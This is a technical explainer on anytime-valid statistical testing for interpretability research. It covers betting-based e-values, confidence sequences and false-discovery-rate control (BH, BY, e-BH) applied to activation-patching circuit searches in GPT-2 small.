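A test of the mean itself can do without a model of the data if the scores have known limits. Let Y be the share of the lost logit difference that comes back when a researcher restores one head's clean output in a corrupted run, and assume for now that it always lies between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the mean of Y is at most m, say 0.1. The researcher starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that Y will exceed m. After t prompts the wealth is

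W_t = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(Y_t − m))

Each λ is the size of a bet. The researcher chooses it before seeing the score it applies to, and keeps it between 0 and 1/m so that the wealth can never become negative.

If m = 0.1, λ = 2 and every prompt shows a recovery of 0.3, then each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.4. The wealth is 14.8 after eight prompts and 20.7 after nine.

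If the null hypothesis is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened earlier, so the researcher can't expect to gain. The wealth after any fixed number of prompts is therefore an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is still an e-value whenever the researcher stops, which makes the running wealth an e-process. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A researcher testing at α = 5% can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

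The proof is short:

1. Imagine a researcher who stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/α. This means setting every later λ to zero, which the rules allow because the decision depends only on past scores. The expected wealth after n prompts is therefore still at most 1.
2. Let p be the probability that the wealth reaches 1/α within n prompts. In those cases the researcher holds at least 1/α, and in all others at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least p/α.
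3. Together these give p/α ≤ 1, so p ≤ α. This holds for every n, however large, and so for the probability of ever reaching 1/α.

The argument doesn't depend on how often a researcher checks the wealth, so they can check it after every prompt and stop for any reason, without recording the number of checks.

Real scores vary, which slows the growth of the wealth. If the recovery alternates between 0 and 0.6, its mean is still 0.3, but the factors are now 0.8 and 2.0. Each pair of prompts therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.6 instead of 1.96, and reaching 20 takes 13 or 14 prompts. Larger bets grow the wealth faster but put more of it at risk. With λ = 10, the largest allowed here, a steady recovery of 0.3 would triple the wealth on each prompt and pass 20 after three. But a single prompt with no recovery would reduce the wealth to zero permanently, whereas with λ = 2 it would reduce it by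 a fifth.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives several rules for setting each bet from the mean and variance of the scores so far. A badly chosen rule makes the test slower to detect a real effect but does not raise the false positive rate.

A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small can apply the Bonferroni correction by raising the threshold from 20 to 20 × 144 = 2,880. Because wealth grows exponentially, reaching this threshold takes only 24 prompts instead of nine in the example with a steady recovery of 0.3. The next section covers e-BH, a less strict correction for e-values that controls the FDR.

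E-values also make it easy to continue someone else's experiment. If one team stops with a wealth of 8, a second team can start from 8. If its own bets on new prompts multiply this by 3, the total is 24, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Ramdas and Wang prove that this is valid even if the second team decides to continue because it has seen the first result. The chain has to include studies that reduced the wealth as well as those that increased it. Each study also has to start from the previous one's final wealth rather than its highest, because the highest wealth can justify a rejection but is not itself an e-value.

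Betting is close to the only way to watch a test as it runs without losing its guarantee, as Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) prove in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*. They show that limiting the error rate at every possible stopping point is the same as limiting the probability of ever making an error. They also show that any method that does this either uses the wealth from a fair game, explicitly or implicitly, or could be replaced by one that does and is at least as good.

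### Confidence sequences

A researcher usually also wants to know how large an effect is. To estimate this, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas play a separate game for every candidate mean m between 0 and 1. In each game, the bettor puts part of the money on the true mean being above m and the rest on it being below m. The game for the true mean is fair, so its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The values of m whose games have not yet reached 20 form a 95% confidence interval.

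These intervals form a confidence sequence when they are calculated after every prompt, and there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the mean only at a single sample size chosen in advance. The researcher can wait until the lower end of the interval passes 0.1 before claiming that a head's mean recovery exceeds 0.1.

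The average score at that moment still tends to be too high, as it does in any experiment that stops on a good result. The interval keeps its guarantee, so it is safer to report than the average.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 paper by the biostatistician Amir Asiaee, applies these tools to interpretability experiments. It asks the researcher to name a distribution of prompts, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The estimand is the mean score over both distributions. For activation patching, the score is the recovery

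Y = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is the logit difference in each run. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

Asiaee compares two kinds of confidence sequence. The simpler one starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of ±√(ln(2/α)/(2n)) around the average of n scores when n is fixed in advance. To allow a look after every prompt, it replaces α with 6α/(π²n²) at the nth look. These amounts add up to α, so this is alpha spending with no limit on the number of looks. After 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 if n had been fixed in advance.

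Much of that extra width is unnecessary. The schedule allocates 61% of the error budget to the first prompt and 15% to the second, when the interval still covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and so cannot be wrong. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes scores could vary as much as their limits allow. The second kind of sequence uses betting, which gives narrower intervals when scores vary little. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, the betting intervals were about ±0.005 after 2,000 prompts.

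Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads from the clean run and counted the prompts needed to certify, with 95% confidence, a mean recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95. The limit was 2,000 prompts.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
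| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting needed about a twentieth of the prompts that Hoeffding's method did. With Hoeffding's method, no circuit reached 0.95 within the limit.

The betting figures could probably be lower still, because Asiaee caps each bet at λ = 0.5. With this cap, even a perfect recovery raises the wealth in the game for 0.90 by only 5% per prompt, so certification takes at least 62 prompts. With the largest bet the rules allow, it would take at least 29. An ordinary test with a preset sample size has the same minimum, since the probability of 29 successes in a row is just under 5% if the true rate is 0.90.

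The table does not help much in choosing a circuit. All five are certified at 0.90 after about the same number of prompts, and even the smallest, three heads that copy the name, recovers 96%. This makes sense because restoring a late head's clean output also restores whatever earlier heads contributed to it. As with any faithfulness score, the certificate would still be true if several of the 13 heads did nothing.

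To test a single head, a researcher would have to compare the circuit with and without it. Asiaee recommends running both versions on the same prompts and betting on the difference, which usually varies less than either score. In a comparison of this kind between two compressed versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, fidelity differed by 0.033. The betting interval of ±0.016 excluded zero, but the Hoeffding interval of ±0.067 did not.

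#### Looking for failures on purpose

A researcher who notices that a circuit fails on certain interventions may want to try more like them, but a plain average of the scores would then no longer estimate the original quantity. Asiaee instead draws, say, 70% of the interventions from the original distribution and 30% from a sampler that favours suspected failures. Each score is then multiplied by a weight, the intervention's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the mixture. If the original distribution picks an intervention 10% of the time and the failure sampler picks it 50% of the time, the mixture picks it 22% of the time and its weight is about 0.45.

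The largest possible weight is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for an intervention that the failure sampler never picks. Without the 70% share, an intervention that the sampler almost never tried could have a very large weight, and one such draw could dominate the average.

The weights keep the estimate valid, but they did not lower the median number of samples needed in the digit-reading network. For a compressed version with a fidelity of about 0.92, certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling, 1,708 with a fixed failure sampler and 3,800 with a sampler that learned from past failures. Showing that a poor version had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 samples with ordinary sampling, 201 with the fixed sampler and 118 with the learning sampler. The learning sampler beat ordinary sampling on three of five random seeds in that second task, so it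 may help expose bad explanations, but five seeds are too few to tell.

#### Coverage under repeated looks

Asiaee also tested how often the intervals contain the true value when they are checked repeatedly during a run. In 500 runs on the digit-reading network, the program checked the interval after every ten samples, up to 2,000, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value at the stopping point in 96.6% of runs, and the 90% intervals in 93.0%. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, another sign that they are wider than necessary. An ordinary 95% interval checked 200 times would exclude the true value at some point in roughly 40% of runs.

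These samples were independent draws from a known distribution, so the experiment supports the mathematics and the code but does not show how the intervals behave on the prompts circuit researchers typically use.

### Clipping can create an effect

Counting recoveries below 0 as 0 can make a head with no average effect appear significant. Suppose restoring a head raises the recovery by 0.1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, so its mean effect is zero. After clipping, the scores are 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.05. With sensible bets, a test of whether the clipped mean exceeds 0.04 will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis eventually, and that rejection is correct for the clipped mean even though the unclipped mean is zero.

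This false effect is larger for noisier heads. If a head's effect is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, its clipped mean is 0.08. If the standard deviation is above 0.25, the clipped mean exceeds the 0.1 from the worked example. Adding prompts only strengthens the evidence for the wrong conclusion.

At the other end of the scale, clipping lowers a circuit's average score. Recoveries of 0.8 and 1.2 average 1.0, but clipping the 1.2 to 1.0 reduces the average to 0.9. The five circuits in Asiaee's table recover nearly everything, so clipping more likely lowered their scores than raised them. Using the same score for single heads is dangerous because most have effects near zero, where clipping raises the average.

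Asiaee considers clipping often acceptable, because extreme values can come from unnatural interventions. For single components, choosing limits on both sides of zero is safer. If effects lie between −1 and 1, the score (effect + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and a mean effect of zero becomes a mean score of 0.5. However, allowing negative effects requires smaller bets. In a test of whether the mean effect exceeds 0.05, the largest safe bet is λ = 20 if effects lie between 0 and 1, but about 0.95 if they can be as low as −1, because a single bad prompt can then cause a much larger loss.

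### Which prompts may count

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the game for m is fair under every betting rule exactly when each score has a mean of m given all the earlier scores. This condition is weaker than independence. The spread of the scores may change from one prompt to the next, and an opponent who sees the bets may even choose the next distribution, as long as its mean is still m. Circuit experiments can still break this condition in several ordinary ways.

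#### Reused prompts

Patching is deterministic, so a second pass through a dataset adds no new information, but the wealth can still keep growing. Suppose a researcher records whether patching changes the model's answer, and the null hypothesis is that it does so on at most 10% of prompts. The true rate is exactly 10%, but by chance the answer changes on 13 of the 100 prompts in the dataset. A result at least this high occurs about one time in five.

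With λ = 1/3, one pass through the dataset multiplies the wealth by 1.3¹³ × 0.967⁸⁷, or about 1.59, which is appropriately weak evidence. If the researcher keeps rerunning the same prompts, the wealth exceeds 20 during the seventh pass. Each prompt may therefore count only once in a given test.

For the same reason, prompts that helped select a head can't also count as evidence for it. One set of new prompts can test many heads, since each test is still valid on its own.

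#### Templates

Researchers often generate indirect-object sentences by inserting names, places and objects into a few templates. Suppose a head recovers 0.2 in half of all templates and nothing in the other half. Its mean recovery is 0.1, so the null hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.1 is true. A researcher picks one template at random and generates all the prompts from it. If the head works on that template, every prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2 (with λ = 2), and the wealth passes 20 after 17 prompts. The false positive rate is therefore 50%, even though no prompt appears twice.

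Drawing a new template at random for every prompt fixes this if the claim concerns only sentences from these templates. Each factor is then 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the game is fair. A claim about sentences in general needs templates that are representative of them. Each template then counts as one observation, however many prompts it produces. In the worked example, eight templates with an average recovery of 0.3 would bring the wealth to 14.8, which is not enough.

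In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether the effect of a head that copies the right name in GPT-2 small depends on an earlier head that suppresses attention to the repeated name. In the median run, altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts and reported the results by template, and all eight templates met the criteria they had set in advance. For a separate part of the study, covering 185 runs that share prompts and tasks, they give counts and make no claim about a wider population.

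#### A fixed set of prompts

Sometimes the claim is only about the prompts in a particular benchmark. A researcher can then run them in random order without repeats and stop early. The scores are no longer independent, because each one changes what remains. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas correct for this by replacing m with the mean that the *remaining* prompts would need to have for the null hypothesis to be true:

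m_t = (N·m − sum of the scores so far) / (number of prompts left)

where N is the size of the set. Suppose the set has 100 prompts and the null hypothesis is that their average recovery is at most 0.1, for a total of at most 10. If the first 20 prompts each show 0.3, they have used up 6. The other 80 can average at most 4/80 = 0.05, so the next score only has to beat 0.05 for the bet to win. After 34 such prompts the total is 10.2, and the null hypothesis is impossible whatever the other 66 show. The certainty extends to these 100 prompts and no further.

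### The price of watching

A test that can be stopped at any time usually has less power than an ordinary test with the same maximum number of prompts. Brannath and Fischer (2026) help explain why in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, which shows that the flexible designs used in clinical trials are equivalent to betting. An ordinary test with 100 prompts is also a bet. Its wealth partway through is the chance that it will still reject if the null hypothesis is true, divided by the 5% significance level. If that chance is 20% after 50 prompts, the wealth is 4. After the last prompt, the wealth is 20 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't.

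An ordinary test therefore bets everything on the 100th prompt and uses its full 5%. The usual betting test often ends with a wealth such as 12, which is too little to reject, or exceeds the required 20 and gains nothing from the excess. Its actual false positive rate is then below 5%, which reduces its power. But a researcher who ends with 12 can continue the test later, which is impossible after ending with 0.

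The betting test needs more prompts than an ordinary test to reach the same power. For example, a head might have a true mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, with a null hypothesis that the mean effect is at most 0.05. As in the earlier example, an ordinary test with 100 prompts then has 80% power. If the effects are normally distributed and the researcher bets as well as possible, which requires guessing the true effect correctly, the betting test has about 64% power with a limit of 100 prompts. It needs a limit of about 145 prompts to reach 80%, although the average run on such a head stops after about 84.

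The extra prompts matter more for idle heads, which almost always run to the limit. Wald's second threshold reduces this problem by letting the researcher drop a head whenever its wealth falls below, say, 0.2. Dropping a head can never raise the false positive rate. With no upper limit on prompts, this test has a power of about 83% and uses an average of about 75 prompts on the real head and about 50 on a head whose true effect is exactly 0.05. When idle heads far outnumber real ones, it needs about half as many prompts as the ordinary test.

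These figures assume the researcher guessed the effect size correctly. An interval that works for any effect size needs more data.

For normally distributed data with a known variance, Ramdas and colleagues give a confidence sequence whose 95% intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as ordinary ones after 100 prompts and twice as wide after 10,000. The sequence needs about 300 prompts to match the ordinary interval at 100. A researcher who can commit to five looks and a maximum sample needs only 3% to 23% more prompts with the group-sequential designs above. Betting is worth the larger number of extra prompts when nobody can say in advance how often they will look or when they will stop.

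## How can false discoveries be limited across thousands of components?

A test with a 5% false positive rate may be good enough for one head, but it would select about 1,600 of 32,000 idle edges. To limit the errors in a whole circuit, a researcher has to require stronger evidence for each component.

The standard methods start from a fixed list of hypotheses. For a circuit search, this means choosing the candidates, the corruption and the threshold δ before the first test, and patching every component in the otherwise intact network. ACDC's hypotheses are not fixed in advance, because the edges it has already removed affect what its next test measures.

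### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate regardless of how the tests depend on each other. With 32,000 edges and a significance level of 10%, each edge needs a p-value of about 0.000003 or less.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the FDR instead. Their procedure, BH, has three steps:

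1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with kα/K, where α is the target FDR.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and select the k components with the smallest p-values.

Suppose ten heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.019, 0.038, 0.048 and five values above 0.2. With a target of 10%, BH compares the p-values in ascending order with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and selects the first five heads. Bonferroni at 10% applies the limit of 0.01 to every head and selects only one.

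The limits rise because a longer list can contain more errors without exceeding the same share. If BH selects k components, its cutoff is kα/K. Even if all K components were idle, only about K × kα/K = kα would have p-values below a fixed cutoff of that size, which is a share α of the k selected. This argument is only intuitive, since k depends on the data.

In the earlier example, 24 of the 144 heads had real effects, and testing every head at the 5% level found 19 of these along with six idle heads. If the tests are independent, BH with a target of 10% finds about 14 real heads and one idle one. Bonferroni at 10% almost never selects an idle head but finds only about six real ones.

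### Components measured on the same prompts

Tests of different components are rarely independent, because a search usually runs them all on the same prompts. Wang and Ramdas (2020) note in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that BH controls the FDR if the p-values are independent or satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a low p-value for an idle component may make low p-values elsewhere more likely, but never less likely. One-sided tests satisfy PRDS if their scores are jointly normal and positively correlated.

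Patching effects may not satisfy PRDS. In the indirect-object circuit, some heads raise the logit difference and others lower it. If both groups respond more strongly to the same prompts, their measured effects will be negatively correlated. To rely on PRDS, a researcher would have to rule out such negative correlations for every idle component.

An example with two idle components and a target of 10% shows how BH can fail. BH selects a component if its p-value is at most 5%, and selects both if both p-values are at most 10%. Suppose the p-values depend on each other as follows:

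- In 5% of searches, only the first is below 5%, and the second is above 10%.
- In another 5%, only the second is below 5%, and the first is above 10%.
- In a further 5%, both are between 5% and 10%.
- In all other searches, both are above 10%.

Each p-value is valid by itself, with a 5% chance of falling below 5% and a 10% chance of falling below 10%. But the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure makes a false discovery in 15% of searches.

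In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that the FDR of BH can never exceed its target by more than a factor of

ℓ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under any dependence between tests. It runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) with α divided by ℓ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of components tested. The divisor is 1.5 for two components and about 10.95 for 32,000, so with 32,000 edges, BY runs BH at 0.91% to meet a 10% target.

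For an edge that ranks 300th among 32,000, the p-value limit is 0.00094 with BH, 0.000086 with BY and 0.0000031 with Bonferroni. Although the BY limit is about 11 times stricter than the BH limit, keeping 80% power takes only about 35% more prompts if effects are roughly normal. Bonferroni takes about 84% more than BH. BY is less useful for short lists. In the example with 144 heads, it finds about six real heads, no more than Bonferroni.

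Neuroscientists who map connections between biological neurons have a similar problem. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons at each of several time lags. It uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%, because the tests may depend on each other in any way.

#### Repeated looks

BH and BY do not correct for repeated looks at the data. Both assume that an idle component has at most a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, at most a 1% chance of one below 0.01, and so on, and repeated looks break this assumption. BY's extra factor only allows for dependence between valid p-values. With enough looks, an idle edge's ordinary p-value eventually falls below any fixed limit, so dividing α by 11 delays the error but does not prevent it.

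Some p-values stay valid under repeated looks, such as 1 divided by the highest wealth a betting test has reached. Even with these, BH can fail to control the FDR if the researcher stops all the tests together. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) gives an example with two such p-values that are independent at every fixed time. The stopping rule depends on both, so the p-values are dependent when the search stops, and BH's FDR rises above its target. BY would still control the FDR, with its usual loss of power.

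### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas avoid the extra factor by using e-values, such as the wealth from a betting test. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα), and selects the top k components.

For example, take ten components and a target FDR of 10%, so that the thresholds are 100/k. Five of the e-values are below 1, and the others are as follows:

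| Rank | E-value | Threshold | Meets its own threshold | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | no | yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 41 | 33.3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | no | no |

e-BH selects four components because the fourth is the last rank to meet its threshold. The largest e-value is below the first-rank threshold of 100, but its component is still selected because the threshold for a list of four is 25. Bonferroni would require an e-value of at least 100 for each component, so it would select none.

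The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. Suppose it selects R components:

1. Every selected e-value is at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value.
2. Each idle component in the list adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. The proportion is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the selected idle components' e-values.
3. E-values are never negative, so including the idle components that e-BH did not select can only increase this sum.
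4. Each idle component's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on each other. With K₀ idle components, the FDR is therefore at most αK₀/K, which is at most α.

The argument fails for p-values because BH uses 1/p where e-BH uses an e-value, and the expected value of 1/p is infinite for an idle component with an ordinary p-value.

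#### Removing components afterwards

The proof uses only the fact that every e-value in the selected list is at least K/(αR), so any other list with this property has the same guarantee. Wang and Ramdas point out that a researcher can therefore require the selected components to form a connected subgraph. This is useful for circuits, because an edge with no path to the output can't contribute to the behaviour.

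However, removing a component raises the threshold for the rest. In the example, a researcher can drop the component with an e-value of 26 because the other three all exceed the new threshold of 33.3. Dropping the one with 60 instead leaves 80, 41 and 26, and 26 is below the new threshold. Excluding it raises the threshold to 50, which excludes 41, and then to 100, which excludes 80, so no components remain.

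Adding components that are certain to pass has the opposite effect. If the researcher adds 100 obviously important components to the list of ten, K becomes 110. The threshold for a list of 105 is then 110/(0.1 × 105), or about 10.5, so the component with an e-value of 12 passes too. The FDR of the whole list is still at most 10%, but all the errors could be among the doubtful components. A researcher who mainly wants to know about new components should therefore test them as a separate list.

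### Stopping the whole search

A researcher may want to watch all the tests at once and stop when the selected circuit looks good. At every step, they can apply e-BH to the tests' current wealth and use the resulting list to decide whether to stop, for example once it contains 100 components. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that the FDR when the search stops is at most α if each test is an e-process given everything the researcher has seen, including the results for other components.

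An e-process that is valid by itself may not meet this condition. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas illustrate this with a fair coin. A bettor starts with 1, and each toss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. A second test uses the same tosses but receives each one a step earlier. After the first toss, a researcher who watches both tests already knows the result of the second toss, and continues the first test only if that result is heads. The bettor ends with 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5, each equally likely. The average is 1.25, above the limit of 1 for an e-value, so the final wealth is not an e-value.

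A circuit search can leak information in the same way if it tests some components faster than others. Suppose it has tested one edge on 500 prompts and another on only the first 100. If the two edges respond similarly, the first edge's results show which of the next 400 prompts will favour the second. A researcher who uses this to decide when to stop has the same advantage as the bettor. In the worst case, the FDR can rise to ℓ times its target. With 32,000 edges and a target of 10%, that limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

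The simplest solution is to run every remaining component on a new prompt before deciding whether to continue. If the prompts are independent draws, each new set of scores is independent of everything the researcher has seen. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, in that case, tests built by multiplying one bet per observation remain valid when run together, however strongly the components' scores on the same prompt depend on each other. Each bet can also use the other components' scores from earlier prompts.

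The researcher should decide whether to stop before reading the next prompt. The theorem allows the researcher to look at some features of the next observation only if the null hypothesis holds for every value of those features. In patching, the prompt and its corruption fully determine the score, but the null hypothesis is about an average over prompts, so it can be true on average and still fail for a particular prompt.

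If the components have to run at different speeds, the researcher can reduce each e-value to make up for the leak. One valid adjustment is to subtract 1 from the square root of the highest wealth so far. To reach an adjusted value of 25, the wealth has to reach 26² = 676. Because wealth on a real component grows roughly exponentially, this takes about twice as many prompts as reaching 25.

The search can also stop testing some components before others. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) shows that e-BH remains valid when tests stop at different times, provided that all are e-processes given the same shared information. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the choice of which hypotheses to test next can depend on earlier results. A search can freeze the wealth of an unpromising edge and use the computing time on others. If it later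 resumes testing that edge, it should use new prompts, because the other edges' results already provide information about the prompts it skipped.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that, conversely, any procedure that controls the FDR at every possible stopping time is equivalent to e-BH applied to some set of processes that are valid given all the information. These processes can be slightly more general than e-processes, since only the sum of the idle components' expected values must be at most K.

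The guarantee covers the list at the moment of stopping, but not every component that e-BH selected during the search, since some may have dropped out as more data arrived. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) also warns that applying FDR procedures repeatedly does not guarantee control when earlier e-values determine whether more data are collected. Someone who wants to keep every component that ever passed can use e-processes with the Bonferroni threshold, K/α, because the probability that even one idle component ever reaches it is at most α. Hartog and Lei prove the same property for a broader class of tests, some of which detect more, in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2026).

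### More discoveries from the same data

e-BH often selects fewer components than it safely could. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its FDR is often far below the target, which reduces its power. Wang and Ramdas suggest multiplying each e-value by a boosting factor, typically between 1.3 and 10 in simple examples. But this requires some knowledge of how the e-value is distributed when the null hypothesis is true. A betting test that assumes only a lower and an upper limit for the scores does not provide this, so its boosting factor is 1.

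Another improvement needs no extra assumptions. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, introduce a closed version of e-BH that always selects at least as many components. It considers every possible set of idle components and accepts a list only if, for each such set,

false share of the list ≤ α × average e-value of the set

One of these sets contains exactly the idle components. Their average e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of false discoveries is at most α.

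In the example with ten components, closed e-BH also selects the fifth, which has an e-value of 12. Suppose this component and the five with e-values below 1 are idle. The false share of a five-component list is then 1/5, or 20%. The average e-value of the six idle components is at least 12/6 = 2, and 10% of that is at least 20%, so the list is acceptable in this case. It also passes for every other possible set of idle components. Adding a sixth component would make the list fail, because the five lowest e-values average less than 1.

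The size of the gain varies. Xu and colleagues improve BY in the same way, and their closed version made 275 discoveries instead of 225 on one dataset with 4,289 hypotheses and a target of 10%. However, *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* reports almost identical results for closed and ordinary e-BH in its experiments. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) has since introduced a closed version of BH, but it still requires a condition such as PRDS.

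If the number of prompts is fixed in advance, BY may be a better choice than e-BH. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* gives a rule of thumb that BY is likely to have more power when (ln p)² exceeds ln K + 0.577, where K is the number of components and p is the largest p-value among those that qualify. For 32,000 edges, p must be below about 0.037, and edges near the cutoff would normally have much smaller p-values. The main reason to use e-BH in a circuit search is therefore that it allows the search to stop at any time.

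### Screening before testing

Testing 32,000 edges on 100 prompts takes 3.2 million patched runs. A search can first use attribution patching, which needs much less compute, to choose, say, 1,000 edges for exact patching. This reduces the patched runs to 100,000.

The tests should use prompts that were not used for screening. Suppose that all 32,000 edges are idle and the search keeps the 1,000 with the largest measured effects. These are the top 3.1%, so each has a one-sided p-value of about 0.031 or less on the screening prompts. If the researcher applies BH to these 1,000 p-values with a target of 10%, the limit for the largest p-value is 0.10, so BH selects all 1,000 edges. On new prompts, with independent tests, BH would select nothing in 90% of searches. Screening with gradients would reduce this bias, because gradient scores match the exact effects only loosely, but would not remove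 it.

If new prompts are scarce, e-BH can reuse the old ones, but with a higher threshold. Wang and Ramdas show that its guarantee holds after any kind of screening if the thresholds are still based on the number of original candidates. To select 100 edges with a target of 10%, each edge then needs an e-value of 32,000/(0.1 × 100) = 3,200. With new prompts, the threshold is based on only the 1,000 remaining edges and falls to 100. Reaching 3,200 takes about 75% more prompts than reaching 100 if wealth grows exponentially.

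Reusing the prompts also rules out early stopping, because a researcher who has seen gradient scores for all of them already knows something about the results to come. The researcher therefore has to fix the number of prompts and the betting rule before screening.

#### Components that screening misses

Testing on new prompts can remove false discoveries, but it can't recover a real component that the screening step dropped because of a misleadingly low gradient score.

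Exact patching can also miss components when it tests them one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's patching effect includes interactions, which depend on the state of other components. These interactions are negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between the clean and patched activations, and they grow with the distance between them. When they are large, ranking components by their individual effects can miss mechanisms that appear only when the researcher patches several components together.

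AtP\*, a refinement of attribution patching that János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, includes a check for missed components. It patches many random subsets of components. For each component the screening left out, it compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A t-test then checks whether the component's effect is significantly smaller than some size θ. If every left-out component passes at the 5% level, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that none has an effect of θ or more. The smallest θ at which they all pass is the upper bound on the effect of any missed component.

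The check needs no correction for multiple tests, because its conclusion is wrong only if a component with an effect of at least θ passes, and that component's own test allows this at most 5% of the time. The bound limits the size of any missed effect but not the number of missed components, and interactions within the random subsets can distort it. It also provides no information about false discoveries among the components the search kept.

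### Use in interpretability so far

As of early December 2026, no published circuit search appears to have used e-BH. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, recommends Bonferroni-corrected confidence sequences for scans of many components. Asiaee calls FDR control with e-values the "immediate next step" and expects it to help most in these scans, where Bonferroni loses the most power.

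*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applies BH to a related problem, testing about 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small. Each test checks whether the directions one component writes to align with those another reads from more than random directions would. The tests use only the model's weights, so a significant connection shows that two components could communicate, not that they do so for a particular behaviour. Across the models in the study, 70% to 89% of head pairs had alignment far from chance, so even perfect error control would not reduce the list to a small circuit.

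The closest use of e-BH is in searches for patterns in a model's behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose such patterns, for example that a model writes longer recipes for certain dishes in French than in English. They tried five existing search methods, none of which included a statistical test, on two text tasks and three image tasks. Every method had an estimated FDR of at least 40%, averaged across tasks.

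The team then spent half of each method's queries on the search and half on testing the proposed patterns with new queries. They converted the p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. This lowered the average FDR to around the target, but it was still too high on some tasks, possibly because some proposed patterns were not properly testable. True discoveries fell by an average of 36% for the same total number of queries.

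There was no list of true patterns to compare with, so the team estimated these figures by retesting every reported pattern on 100 queries. A circuit search could similarly check its selected edges by patching them on a large set of new prompts.

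## What if each test depends on the results of the ones before?

The procedures described so far for controlling the FDR start from a complete list of hypotheses. ACDC can't provide one because each removal changes what the next test measures.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and either one alone is almost as effective as both together. The average logit difference is 3.00 with both heads intact, 2.96 with either one patched, and 1.00 with both patched. A search that works like ACDC removes a head if the measured drop is below 0.04, and it tests A first.

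A's true effect is exactly at the threshold, so whether A stays depends on sampling noise. If the search removes A, B's effect rises to 1.96 and B stays in practically every run. If the search keeps A, B's effect is only 0.04, and whether B stays also depends on noise. With independent errors, the search returns only B in half of all runs, only A in a quarter, and both in a quarter. If it tested B first, it would return only A in half of all runs, only B in a quarter, and both in a quarter.

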